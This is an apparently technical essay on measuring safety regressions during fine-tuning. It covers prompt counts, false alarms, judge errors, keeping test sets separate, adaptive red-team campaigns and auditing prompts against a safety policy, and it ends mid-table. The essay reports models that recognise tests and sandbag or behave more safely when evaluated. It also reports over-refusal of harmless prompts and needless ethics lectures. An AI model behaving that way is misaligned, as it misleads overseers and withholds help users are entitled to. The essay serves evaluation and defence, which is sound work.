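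A training controller has to detect changes, which is harder because both measurements contain error. The usual approximation for the number of prompts per measurement is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁ · (1 − p₁) + p₂ · (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, does this kind of calculation. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the answer is about 430 prompts.

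| Rise in failure rate | Independent prompts per measurement |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| 5% to 20% | about 70 |
| 5% to 24% | about 50 |

A stratum of 50 prompts can therefore reliably detect only a severe loss of refusals. A stream of 200 has room for 66 prompts per style, which can detect a slightly smaller change, from 5% to about 21%. If the developer can add prompts to only some strata, the disguised styles are a good choice. *RAS* (2026), which measures refusal from a model's internal states, found that scores varied more between jailbreak prompts than between plain ones, so larger sets helped most with jailbreak prompts.

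Rewordings of one intent are not independent. If 66 intents are each written in three styles, and answers to the same intent have a correlation of 0.5, the 198 prompts give only as much precision as 198 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 99 independent prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) allows for this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates the error. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

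### Reusing the same prompts

The figure of 430 assumes new prompts for each measurement. A stream normally reuses its prompts, which helps because a hard prompt is hard both times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. Let b be the share of prompts that the model handled correctly before but fails now, and c the share that changed in the other direction. The number of prompts needed is then

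n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If the failure rate rises from 5% to 10% because 5% of prompts start to fail and none recover, about 150 prompts are enough. If 7% start to fail and 2% recover, the number is about 275. If the failures before and after are independent, it is back to 430.

The saving depends on how often answers to the same prompt change by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single answer matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, while the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time.

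Always choosing the most likely token reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B the same 200 mathematics problems twice with that setting, and 15 verdicts changed. Most of the changes came from processing many requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. In a separate test, 16 verdicts changed with 64 requests in parallel and 4 with one request at a time. The same can happen outside mathematics, to any answer that is close to a tie.

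A developer might sample more answers per prompt instead of writing more prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts, first with 5 answers each and then with 150. The share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Extra answers therefore help show what a persistent user could obtain. They also reduce random flips in a prompt-by-prompt comparison, but they can't make a narrow set of prompts represent a wider one.

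### What zero failures in 100 prompts proves

A model that fails each prompt with probability p passes all of n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 prompts, that is 0.6% if the true failure rate is 5%, about 5% if it is 3%, and 37% if it is 1%. A perfect score on 100 prompts therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the model has to pass 299 prompts without a failure to give the same confidence that the rate is below 1%.

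Kaur also asks how much a perfect score should change someone's mind. Suppose the model's failure rate is either an unacceptable 1% or an acceptable 0.5%. A perfect score multiplies the odds of the worse rate by

((1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005))ⁿ

which is 0.60 for 100 prompts. Halving the odds takes 138 prompts, and cutting them to a tenth takes 458. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, even a perfect score on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, lowers the odds by only 23%. A few hundred prompts can give good evidence about common failures, but for rare and catastrophic ones Kaur argues that developers need other kinds of evidence.

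These limits apply only to the kind of prompt tested, so refusing a hundred direct requests puts no limit on the failure rate for role-play prompts.

### Frequent checks and false alarms

A run of 1,000 steps with a check every 50 has 20 checks. If the developer compares eight rates with the starting model's at each check, that makes 160 comparisons. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about eight of them will be false alarms if nothing has changed. These tend to cluster, because an unusually lucky score for the starting model makes every later score look worse. Measuring the starting model several times and pooling the results reduces this risk.

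The developer could set a stricter threshold by dividing the 5% by 160. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole run below 5%, but raises the number of prompts needed from 430 to about 1,090. *evalci* offers two less strict corrections, Holm's method and the Benjamini-Hochberg method. Both rank all the results before deciding which are significant, so they suit a final report better than a controller, which has to act before the later results exist.

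A simpler rule is to act only when two checks in a row show the same decline. If their errors were independent, the expected number of false alarms would fall from eight to fewer than one. Waiting for the second check delays action by 50 steps, so the developer may prefer to repeat a suspicious check at once with new answers.

The best way to measure the real false-alarm rate is to run the whole procedure on a model that isn't training. Xu and colleagues did this for self-training methods and found that several apparent effects also occurred in the frozen model. In the same study, a refusal test with too few prompts had falsely suggested a 10-point loss of safety. Testing a frozen starting model may still underestimate the noise. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same safety test five times on each model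 and found that scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

### ProxyMix with fewer checks and more noise

ProxyMix's policy has no alarm threshold, so noise affects the data mixture directly. Its rescaling may make this worse because it divides each loss by the spread of that loss's past values. If the safety loss is steady, most of that spread is noise, and dividing by it makes small fluctuations look as large as a real change. The trend adds more noise because it is the difference between two noisy values.

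Shihab and colleagues tested less frequent checks and a noisy validation stream on LLaMA-3-8B.

| Setting | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Check every 50 steps | 66.9 | 8.6 |
| Check every 100 steps | 65.8 | 9.5 |
| Check every 200 steps | 64.9 | 10.6 |
| Noisy validation stream | 64.4 | 11.2 |

These scores measure task performance, not safety, and refusals could have degraded more or less than the tasks did. Even the noisy version scored higher than the best competing method, InsCL, at 63.5.

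In Shihab and colleagues' experiments, adding noise reduced accuracy by 2.5 points, while checking a quarter as often reduced it by 2.0. This weakly suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should run fewer checks with more prompts in each. However, they don't report the kind or amount of noise, so we can't tell from these results how to divide the budget. Long gaps between checks are also risky because refusals can weaken within 25 steps, as Cao and colleagues found. Developers could avoid much of this trade-off by using a score that takes little compute for frequent checks.

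### The loss on a stored refusal

The score that takes the least compute is the model's loss on a refusal that the developer has stored for each prompt. The system runs the prompt and the refusal through the model once and records how probable the refusal was, without generating an answer or using a judge. Because there is no random sampling, measuring the same checkpoint twice gives almost exactly the same number.

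The loss also changes before the behaviour does. Suppose the probability that the model opens with a refusal falls from 99% to 70%. A model that always gives its most likely answer still refuses, so a judge detects no change, but the loss on that opening has risen by ln(0.99/0.70), or about 0.35.

Scoring only the opening of a response avoids averaging over a long refusal, which makes a change in the first word harder to detect. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* measures the total probability of 22 common refusal openings. In five code models, fine-tuning on harmful examples cut this score from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The fine-tuning was a deliberate attack, so the result shows that the score responds to severe damage, but not how well it tracks a slow decline.

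In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on intermediate values. They reworded harmless prompts to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more likely to refuse them, and measured the loss on one fixed sentence, "I can't fulfill that request." For each of 100 original prompts, they chose four rewordings with progressively lower losses. As the average loss per token fell from 1.19 to 0.89, 0.58 and 0.26, the share of prompts the model refused rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%.

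The loss can be misleading. In a larger set of 1,000 prompts, reworded in the same way, the model did not refuse 658. For those prompts, the fixed refusal had typically become about ten million times more likely than for the original wording, but it was still too unlikely for the model to produce. Nearly two thirds of the change in log-probability came from the first word, "I", which can also begin a helpful answer. Wang and colleagues describe the loss as a proxy for the tendency to refuse. They also compared different prompts on one model before fine-tuning, while a controller compares the same prompts at different checkpoints.

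The loss on a stored refusal also rises if the model learns to decline in different words or to give a careful partial answer, even though the behaviour is still safe. Storing several acceptable openings helps with new wording, but it helps less with partial answers, which can begin like any other answer.

### How far judges can be trusted

A judged answer is closer to what users would see. But the judge makes errors, and these add to the random variation between answers.

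The crudest judge checks answers against a list of refusal phrases. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used three judges to score answers to harmful requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. On 150 combinations of request and model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 96.0% with keyword matching, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model that checked for specific and convincing help. Many of the answers were neither refusals nor help. Of 50 answers from Vicuna, 31 just translated the request back into English.

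The classifier wasn't always more lenient than the language model. It found no successes for an attack based on nested science-fiction scenes, while the language model found a success rate of 37.3%. Changing the judge mid-run could therefore make the model being fine-tuned appear to improve in some strata and worsen in others.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four common judges with 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. The test was harder than a validation stream would be, because it used only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to score. People agreed with that judge in only 22% of cases. The result still suggests that judges do worst when the model neither clearly refuses nor clearly helps, and those are the cases a controller most needs to get right.

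Even a judge with a constant error rate makes changes harder to detect. Suppose it recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A true ASR of 5% then appears as 9.25%, and a true ASR of 10% as 13.5%. The measured rise is 4.25 points instead of 5, and the higher rates have more sampling variance, so detecting the rise takes about 870 independent prompts instead of about 430.

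The problem is worse if the judge's errors change during fine-tuning. In the same example, suppose the true ASR stays at 5% while the share of safe answers that the judge wrongly flags rises from 5% to 10%. The measured ASR rises from 9.25% to 14%, and the controller adds refusals to correct an increase that didn't happen.

### A judge that misreads fine-tuned answers

In a similar case, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026, *Lost in Refusal*) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They then tested it on 291 harmful requests in each language and scored the answers with Qwen3Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The share of Korean answers that it flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, averaged over three training runs. There was no detectable change in English.

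Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the runs without knowing which model had produced them. All three found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning, with rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with 14.1 for the guard model. One author had also read two sets of answers and found no significant rise, but the counts (1 against 5 on 94 prompts, and 5 against 11 on 145) were too small to settle the question. The loss of safety was probably real, but smaller than the guard model's scores indicated.

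After fine-tuning, the guard model also flagged 5.5 points more of the Korean answers to *harmless* prompts, which suggests it was reacting partly to the style of the new answers. If all of those extra flags were errors, and such errors were equally common on harmful prompts, the 12.7-point rise on harmful prompts would shrink to 7.2 points. This correction is rough because the harmless prompts look dangerous, nobody checked the answers to them, and a model that refuses less will answer more of them.

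The controller can address this by having the same judge label answers to the stream's harmless prompts as safe or unsafe, as well as checking them for refusals. If harmful labels rise on both kinds of prompt, a person should read a sample before the controller adds many more refusals. The developer should also check every language the product will serve. The Korean rate rose to about 18% even when the training data contained no Korean, and this rise would not have shown up in an English stream.

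A sensible arrangement is to measure the loss on refusal openings at least every 50 steps, and to judge actual answers every 200 steps or whenever the loss moves sharply. People read a blind sample of the answers, mainly those where the loss and the judge disagree, plus a smaller random selection of the others. The random selection can catch cases where the loss and the judge are both wrong in the same direction.

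### When the stream stops being an independent measure

Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints, each with a true ASR of 10%. The developer measures each on 100 prompts, which gives a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 scores will average about 4% or 5%. A developer who keeps that checkpoint and reports its score will claim less than half the true rate, although the checkpoint is no safer than the others.

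New answers to the same prompts would remove some of this luck. But checking whether training has produced behaviour that suits only these prompts requires prompts from outside the training loop.

ProxyMix's policy learns from a reward that includes a safety score, and Shihab and colleagues also use that score's formula to report their safety results. They promise to release fixed training, validation and test splits, but don't say whether the reported safety scores come from prompts that the reward did not use. If the prompts were the same, ProxyMix had an advantage over methods such as random replay, which don't use the safety score.

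The 7.4-point gain from the safety reward is therefore the most doubtful part of the result, because some of it could come from fitting the stream.

The bias may well be small. The policy learned from the reward on a small proxy model, and it can influence the large model only by setting the proportions of a few parts of the training data every 50 steps. The large model therefore can't memorise individual prompts, as it could if they were in the replay buffer. But a policy can still learn a mixture that suits the kinds of prompt in the stream, and a test on the same stream would not show worse results on other kinds.

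### A study that tested on other sets

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used different datasets for choosing training settings and for final testing. They trained models to respond to a disguised request as they would to the plain one, using data built from HarmBench. They chose among training settings using HarmBench again for harmful prompts and OR-Bench for harmless ones. They then ran the final tests on four other sets: ClearHarm and WildGuardTest for attacks, and XSTest and WildJailbreak for harmless prompts.

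On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the more effective version of the method cut ASR on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over both attack sets, ASR was 5.7%, but the model answered only 75.5% of the harmless prompts. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this over-refusal to choosing the settings with the best harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness. Some other settings gave smaller safety gains but reduced helpfulness less. Results from the selection sets alone would have been less convincing about both safety and helpfulness.

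The test measured attack success much more precisely than over-refusal. It had 3,108 attack prompts, and the 95% interval for ASR ran from 4.7% to 6.8%. With only 191 harmless prompts, the interval for the share answered ran from 66.5% to 83.8%. The attack prompts mixed jailbreak techniques from training with new ones, so the average ASR doesn't show how well protection extended to new techniques.

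### Keeping the sets apart

A developer with a controller can use the same principle with four sets.

| Set | What it decides | Intents | Attack styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer | What the model learns | Group A | All except a reserved style |
| Validation stream | How the controller adjusts training | Group B | All except the reserved style |
| Selection set | Which policy, settings or checkpoint the developer keeps | Group C | All except the reserved style |
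| Final test | Nothing in training | Group D, partly written after training | All, including the reserved style |

The developer should divide the *intents* among the sets before writing different versions of each one. If a direct request for a forged sick note is in the replay buffer, then its past-tense, role-play and Korean versions can't go in the final test. Nikkumbh and colleagues checked for overlap in their training and task data by identifier and with MinHash, an algorithm that finds texts with many fragments in common. These checks catch copies and light edits but would miss most rewordings of this kind. A language model can propose groups of prompts with the same intent, and a person can check the doubtful ones.

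Testing on different prompts from the same source is a weak form of separation. One of the repairs in *Lost in Refusal* mixed 47 of the original model's refusals into the training data, taken from the same benchmark as the test but from different prompts. The repair reduced the number of flagged answers, but part of its success could come from that benchmark's topics and phrasing. Using a second source for the final test, as Irpan and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

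At least one attack style should appear only in the final test, such as requests hidden in computer code or in a language that the product supports but the stream doesn't cover. The model's result on that style is a rough guide to how it would handle a style that nobody thought of. The drawback is that training gives the model no direct protection against the reserved style. If the model does badly on it, the developer will want to add it to the buffer and the stream, and must then reserve a different style for the next test.

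Some of the final prompts should be new and written by people who haven't seen the stream. These prompts also let the developer estimate how far training has fitted the stream, provided the developer tests the original model on them too. Suppose fine-tuning raises ASR from 3% to 4% on the stream and from 5% to 9% on new prompts in the same styles. The rise is 1 point on the stream and 4 on the new prompts, so the stream understates the damage by about 3 points. Without the original model's scores, the developer couldn't tell whether the new prompts were just harder.

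The final test should also cover several training runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data with five random seeds, and after four passes the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. If two controllers are each tested on only one run, a difference of that size between them could be due to the seed alone.

### Attackers who adapt

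Fixed prompts don't test how the finished model responds to someone who studies it and changes tactics. In experiments by Obidov and colleagues, a defence trained on plain requests rejected 96% of ordinary attacks but only 85% of attacks adapted to it. The last part of the test should therefore give skilled testers, or an automated attacker, a fixed number of attempts against the final model.

Such a campaign can provide much more evidence per attempt than a list of prompts. Kaur imagines one that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. With a fixed set, if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and safe models on 0.05%, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reduce the odds as much. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning holds for any attack that separates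 safe models from unsafe ones. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third.

The developer should run the same attack campaign, with the same number of attempts, on the original model, a version fine-tuned without the controller, and the version fine-tuned with it. A high success rate against all three would mean that the attack is strong but give little information about whether the controller helped.

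Once the developer uses the final test's results to change the training, that test becomes another validation set. The final test for the next version needs new prompts and, ideally, new testers.

### Models that recognise a test

Separating the sets doesn't help if the model behaves differently whenever it detects a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise, and the same ability could let a model behave more safely in a test than it would with real users. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026), reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. Astra is a frontier model, and a small fine-tuned model may be much less able to recognise a test and change its behaviour.

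More prompts of the same kind would not solve the problem. If the model decides once whether it is being tested and then follows one policy throughout, its errors on all the prompts are related, and a thousand refusals may be little better evidence than ten. The developer can make the test harder to recognise by placing some harmful requests inside ordinary-looking work, with the product's real system prompt, typical documents and a few routine messages beforehand. As a rough check, the developer can compare the ASR on these requests with the ASR on the same requests in benchmark form. A higher ASR in the realistic version would be a warning, but the extra context could also weaken refusals by itself, so the developer should add harmless text of the same length around the benchmark version too.

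## Auditing the prompts against a safety policy

A safety validation stream can have enough prompts, a reliable judge and a separate final test, and still have no prompts about a rule the developer cares about. Shihab and colleagues advise developers who deploy a training controller to audit the stream against their safety policy and "update both together". They call this standard practice and give no procedure, but software testing offers one.

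The developer checks that every rule in the policy has prompts that test it, which finds behaviour that the stream leaves unmeasured. The developer also checks that each prompt traces back to a rule and has an expected response. This second check finds prompts that push the controller towards unintended behaviour, such as refusing something that the policy permits.

### From a policy to a table

Written policies often put several prohibitions into one sentence, so the developer first has to split them into rules. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, present POLARIS, a system that does this with a language model. It turns "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" into two rules, then writes each as a logical statement:

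for all x, y, …: conditions(x, y, …) ⇒ violation of rule R

The conditions name the people, objects and actions involved. POLARIS then generates test prompts that meet the conditions, so every prompt traces back to a clause. Lu and colleagues applied it to 16 policies from nine AI companies and to the prohibitions in four Chinese regulations. A language model checked the logical statements and rated 92% of them correct. At that rate, a policy with twelve rules would have about one wrong, so a person should compare each rule with the original text.

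A rule is ready for testing when two people who know the policy usually agree on whether the same answer breaks it. The rule doesn't have to be written in formal logic.

POLARIS covers only what a policy forbids. A stream also needs the permitted side of each rule, or there is no basis for writing its harmless prompts. For the sick note example, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
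|---|---|
| Rule | No help with forging documents |
| Forbidden | Text or a layout that could pass as a note from a real clinic |
| Permitted | The history of forgery, general warning signs, a generic letter, a story with an incomplete note |
| Expected response to a forbidden request | Declines to write the note; may explain how to get a real one |
| Expected response to a permitted request | Helps without objecting |

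OpenAI uses a similar format in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that most of the Spec's examples pair a compliant answer with a violating one, often for a request near the boundary of a rule. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer provides the plan, while the violating answer insists on discussing the ethics first. A judge that checks only for refusals would miss this violation because the answer doesn't refuse the request.

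Next, the developer draws up a table with a row for each rule and a column for each attack style, and counts the harmful and harmless *intents* in each cell. Counting prompts would be misleading, since RedQueen's 56,000 conversations, for example, contain only 656 distinct intents. Here are three rows from an imaginary table with a target of 50 intents, where each entry gives harmful intents first and harmless ones second:

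| Rule | Direct | Indirect | Role-play | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged documents | 50 / 50 | 50 / 20 | 50 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| False statements to an employer | 50 / 50 | 50 / 35 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Dangerous drug doses | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 15 | 0 / 0 |

Any entry below the target is a gap. If a style makes no sense for a rule, the developer should write down the reason instead of leaving the cell blank.

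Few developers can fill every gap at once, so they must decide which to fill first. A common method is to rate each harm's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. But this ranks rare catastrophes too low. Help with a weapon might score 5 × 1 = 5, less than a common nuisance at 2 × 4 = 8. It is safer to fill all the gaps in the most severe class first and use the product to order the rest.

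### From the prompts back to the policy

The check in the other direction starts with the prompts and matches each one to the rule it tests. Lu and colleagues found that 92.9% of POLARIS's prompts fitted the policy, compared with 88.9% of prompts that a model wrote directly from the policy text. Even at 92.9%, about 340 prompts in a set of 4,800 would not fit the policy.

If no rule in the policy covers a prompt, the policy may be missing a rule, which the developer should add. Otherwise, the prompt penalises the model for doing something permitted, and the developer should relabel it as harmless or remove it.

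The expected responses also need checking. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public test sets that ask models to apply written rules, mostly to tax, benefits and office work. In one set of tax returns, the instructions required replacing a negative subtotal with zero, but the program that computed the expected answers skipped this step. Correcting the program changed 27 of the 300 expected answers and narrowed the gap between two of the models from 14 returns to 4.

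In another test set, the task was to judge whether a record of actions broke a given policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, covering 780 records. A model that answers consistently can't match both labels, so a controller that received such scores would be responding to an error that training can't remove. Identical prompts with different labels are easy to find in a stream. Near-duplicates are also worth checking, though a small change in wording can justify a different label.

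### Ninety-six cells and pairwise coverage

Suppose the policy has twelve rules. With four attack styles and a harmful and a harmless version of each, the table has

12 × 4 × 2 = 96 cells

and 50 prompts per cell make 4,800 prompts. That is too many to run every 50 steps, and the replay buffer, the selection set and the final test need intents of their own.

Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. One solution is *pairwise coverage*, which means choosing tests so that every pair of values from two different settings occurs in at least one test, without testing every combination. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with four settings, two with three values each and two with two. There are 36 combinations, minus any that a constraint rules out, but nine tests cover all the permitted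 pairs.

In the safety table, the pairs are rule with style, rule with version, and style with version. There are 12 × 4 = 48 pairs of rule and style, so at least 48 cells are necessary. The following pattern shows that 48 are also enough:

| Rules | Direct | Indirect | Role-play | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-numbered | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless |
| Even-numbered | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |

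Every rule now has prompts in every style, every rule has both versions, and so does every style. The total drops to 2,400 prompts.

Half of the 48 pairs of rule and style have no harmful prompt. If forgery is rule 1, the stream has harmless indirect questions about forgery and harmful indirect questions about other subjects, but no harmful indirect question about forgery. A model could start to explain forgery whenever someone asks in the past tense, and no score would change. Pairwise coverage misses failures that need three factors at once. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests image classifiers under combinations of disturbances, notes that covering larger combinations catches more failures but takes more computation.

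The guarantee also depends on how the developer defines the factors, a point *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, makes about its own disturbances. In the safety table, the developer could combine style and version into a single factor with eight values, one of which would be "harmful role-play". Covering every pair of rule and value would then take 12 × 8 = 96 cells, the full table. The saving in cells came entirely from treating version (harmful or harmless) as a separate factor from style, which is a poor choice because a harmless role-play about forgery is no substitute for a harmful one.

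Pairwise coverage is more useful for additional factors. Suppose the product supports three languages and has two system prompts. At 50 prompts per cell, the full table grows to 96 × 6 = 576 cells, or 28,800 prompts. The developer can instead keep the original 96 cells and rotate the six combinations of language and system prompt within each one. Each combination then gets about eight prompts per cell, and the total stays at 4,800. Eight prompts are too few for a separate score, but they can reveal a complete failure, and the developer can pool the results for each language across all the rules.

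Pooling prompts across rules can also make frequent checks practical, because a controller that scores each style separately doesn't need 50 prompts on every rule. With five per cell, the stream has 480 prompts, including 60 harmful and 60 harmless ones for each style. If their intents are independent, 60 prompts can reliably detect a rise in failures from 5% to about 22%. The developer can run this smaller version during training and the full 4,800 prompts on the few checkpoints that might become the finished model. The full run would show if one rule had failed while the average for its style stayed steady.

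### Testing whether a cell can detect damage

A full cell may still measure very little, because the prompts may be so blatant that even a badly damaged model refuses them, or the judge may accept bad answers. According to *M$^3$-Test*, later evaluations of coverage measures for neural networks found that higher coverage did not always go with finding more defects. The paper therefore rates a set of tests by the failures it exposes.

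Xiao and Cai tested scorers by giving them deliberately wrong replies. One office task required an agent to tell each manager what some equipment would cost and whether the budget covered it. Replies that omitted or reversed the budget decision got full marks as long as the totals were right. In a scheduling task, the instructions allowed a gap of at most one hour between requests, but the scorer checked for 24 hours and accepted a gap of two. Scorers can also reject correct answers. One tax scorer deleted decimal points, which turned $259,487.13 into about $26 million. Correcting this and a smaller fault raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 for each of three models.

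A developer can test a safety judge by writing four answers for each rule in the policy: a clear violation, a violation that begins with a polite refusal, a careful partial answer and an unnecessary refusal. The developer then checks that the judge labels all four correctly. This is quick and needs no training run, but it doesn't show that the prompts would draw bad answers from a model whose safety has been damaged.

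This requires the developer to damage a model on purpose. The developer should do so in a sandbox, an isolated system with no users or network access, and delete the model afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning without replay may be enough, since Guo and colleagues undid most of a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 everyday examples. A team that compares replay methods may already have a damaged model from its runs without replay.

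The developer saves several checkpoints, from slightly to severely damaged, and scores every cell on each. People read a sample of the answers without knowing which checkpoint they came from. There are three likely results:

- The readers find more harmful answers as the damage grows, and the score gets worse too. The cell is sensitive.
- The readers find more harmful answers, but the score stays flat. The judge or the scoring is at fault.
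- Neither the readers nor the score detects a change. Either the prompts are too easy to refuse, or the model has kept its refusals on this subject. New, better disguised prompts for the same rule can show which.

The slightly damaged checkpoints matter most. Fewer than ten prompts would reveal a rise in attack success rate (ASR) from 5% to 65%, so detecting it is weak evidence that the cell would catch an early decline. Harmless cells need the opposite kind of damage, which the developer can produce by training a copy of the model on refusals alone.

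General damage weakens refusals in every style, while the failure that a controller is most likely to miss may affect only one. The developer can imitate such a failure without any further training, by replacing some of the healthy model's role-play answers with the damaged model's answers to the same prompts. If h is the healthy model's failure rate, d the damaged model's and m the share of prompts with replaced answers, chosen at random, the expected failure rate is

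(1 − m) · h + m · d

With h = 5%, d = 65% and m = 25%, it is 20%. The developer can raise m from zero to find the smallest drop in role-play refusals that would trigger the controller. If the controller uses losses, as ProxyMix's frozen policy does, the developer would replace the losses on those prompts instead of the answers.

### Hazard taxonomies as a starting list

A developer without a detailed policy might use a published list of hazards for the rows. *AILuminate*, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has twelve categories, including violent and nonviolent crimes, suicide and self-harm, privacy, hate, defamation and specialised advice, which covers elections, finance, health and law. Version 1.0 has more than 24,000 prompts, or about 2,000 per category. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* says that half are public for practice and half are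 private. A page from the AI Alliance describes version 1.1.

AIR-Bench 2024 divides risks much more finely, into 314 categories taken from government regulations and company policies. It has 5,694 prompts, about 18 per category. AILuminate therefore gives a more precise score for each category, while AIR-Bench is better for finding a subject that the policy's writers overlooked.

Neither list can replace the developer's own policy, because a prompt's category doesn't determine the expected response. Forged sick notes would presumably come under nonviolent crimes in AILuminate, but the developer still has to decide whether the model may describe how people forged them in the 1970s. A firm building an assistant for lawyers wants it to give legal advice that another developer would count as a failure. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes guidelines for sorting answers into "violating"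 and "non-violating". Such labels probably don't penalise over-refusal, so the developer still has to supply the harmless half of the table.

The lists work better as a check on the policy. For each category, the developer either names the rule that covers it or records why the product doesn't need one. The private half of AILuminate could also be part of a final test.

Automatic measures of the overlap between two lists are unreliable. Lu and colleagues counted a prompt from another test set as covered if POLARIS had generated one close enough in meaning. POLARIS covered 29% of AIR-Bench with a strict similarity threshold and 95% with a loose one. For SOS-Bench, a set of dangerous science questions, the figures were 9% and 95%. Because a developer could greatly change the reported coverage by choosing a different threshold, matching prompts to rules by hand is worth the effort, at least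 for the most severe rules.

### OpenAI's Model Spec as a hard case

Prohibitions are fairly easy to turn into rows, but guidance that relies on judgement is harder. OpenAI's Model Spec has moved towards such guidance. In October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. No list of prompts can cover those situations in advance.

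The change is smaller than it sounds. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and finds the red lines unchanged and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users much the same. Mowshowitz regards the values as principles for action, which makes them closer to rules than to descriptions of character. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection.

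The firm limits and the defaults both fit into the table as rows, but the expected response for a default depends on who has given which instruction. The developer can test this by sending the same request with and without an instruction to lift the rule. The answer should change only if the rule is a default. A model that still applies a default after being instructed to lift it fails the test, even if its answer looks cautious.

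Some of the new guidance is also specific. One passage, as Mowshowitz quotes it, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a test. A developer can check this with pairs of tasks that differ only in whether they contain signs of a test.

The remaining cases are those in which values conflict. In one example from the Spec, a user wants to send an angry email that they may later regret. The model may mention the possible regret, but it shouldn't treat its guess about the user's future feelings as a decision the user has made. Several answers are acceptable, including a draft with a brief word of caution, but refusing to write the email or quietly making it polite would be a failure. For such cases, the developer can record the range of acceptable answers and the failures on each side, then have several people label sample answers. If they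 often disagree, the case should go to periodic human review and be left out of the controller's score.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several principles lead to the same response. Such examples give little guidance on what to do when the principles conflict. Similarly, if two readings of a rule lead to the same expected response on all of a row's prompts, the auditor can't tell from that row which reading the model has learned. The auditor should look for at least a few prompts on which the two readings lead to different expected responses.

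OpenAI has published its own set of tests, Model Spec Evals, meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. The tests are based on the version before the October revision. A set like this is useful for finding sections that a model handles badly, but a few examples per statement are too few to steer training.

### Keeping the policy and the prompts in step

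The policy and the prompts should share a version number. Each prompt needs a record of the rule it tests, its expected response and the policy version that response comes from, and each score needs a record of the judge. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a score changed because of the model or the test. OpenAI, for example, attributes a small part of its models' apparent improvement to measuring older models against more recent policies.

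Five kinds of event should trigger a revision:

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Policy change | A firm limit becomes a default | Update expected responses; add prompts in which someone lifts the rule |
| New attack style | Requests hidden in computer code | Add a column and fill the most severe rows first |
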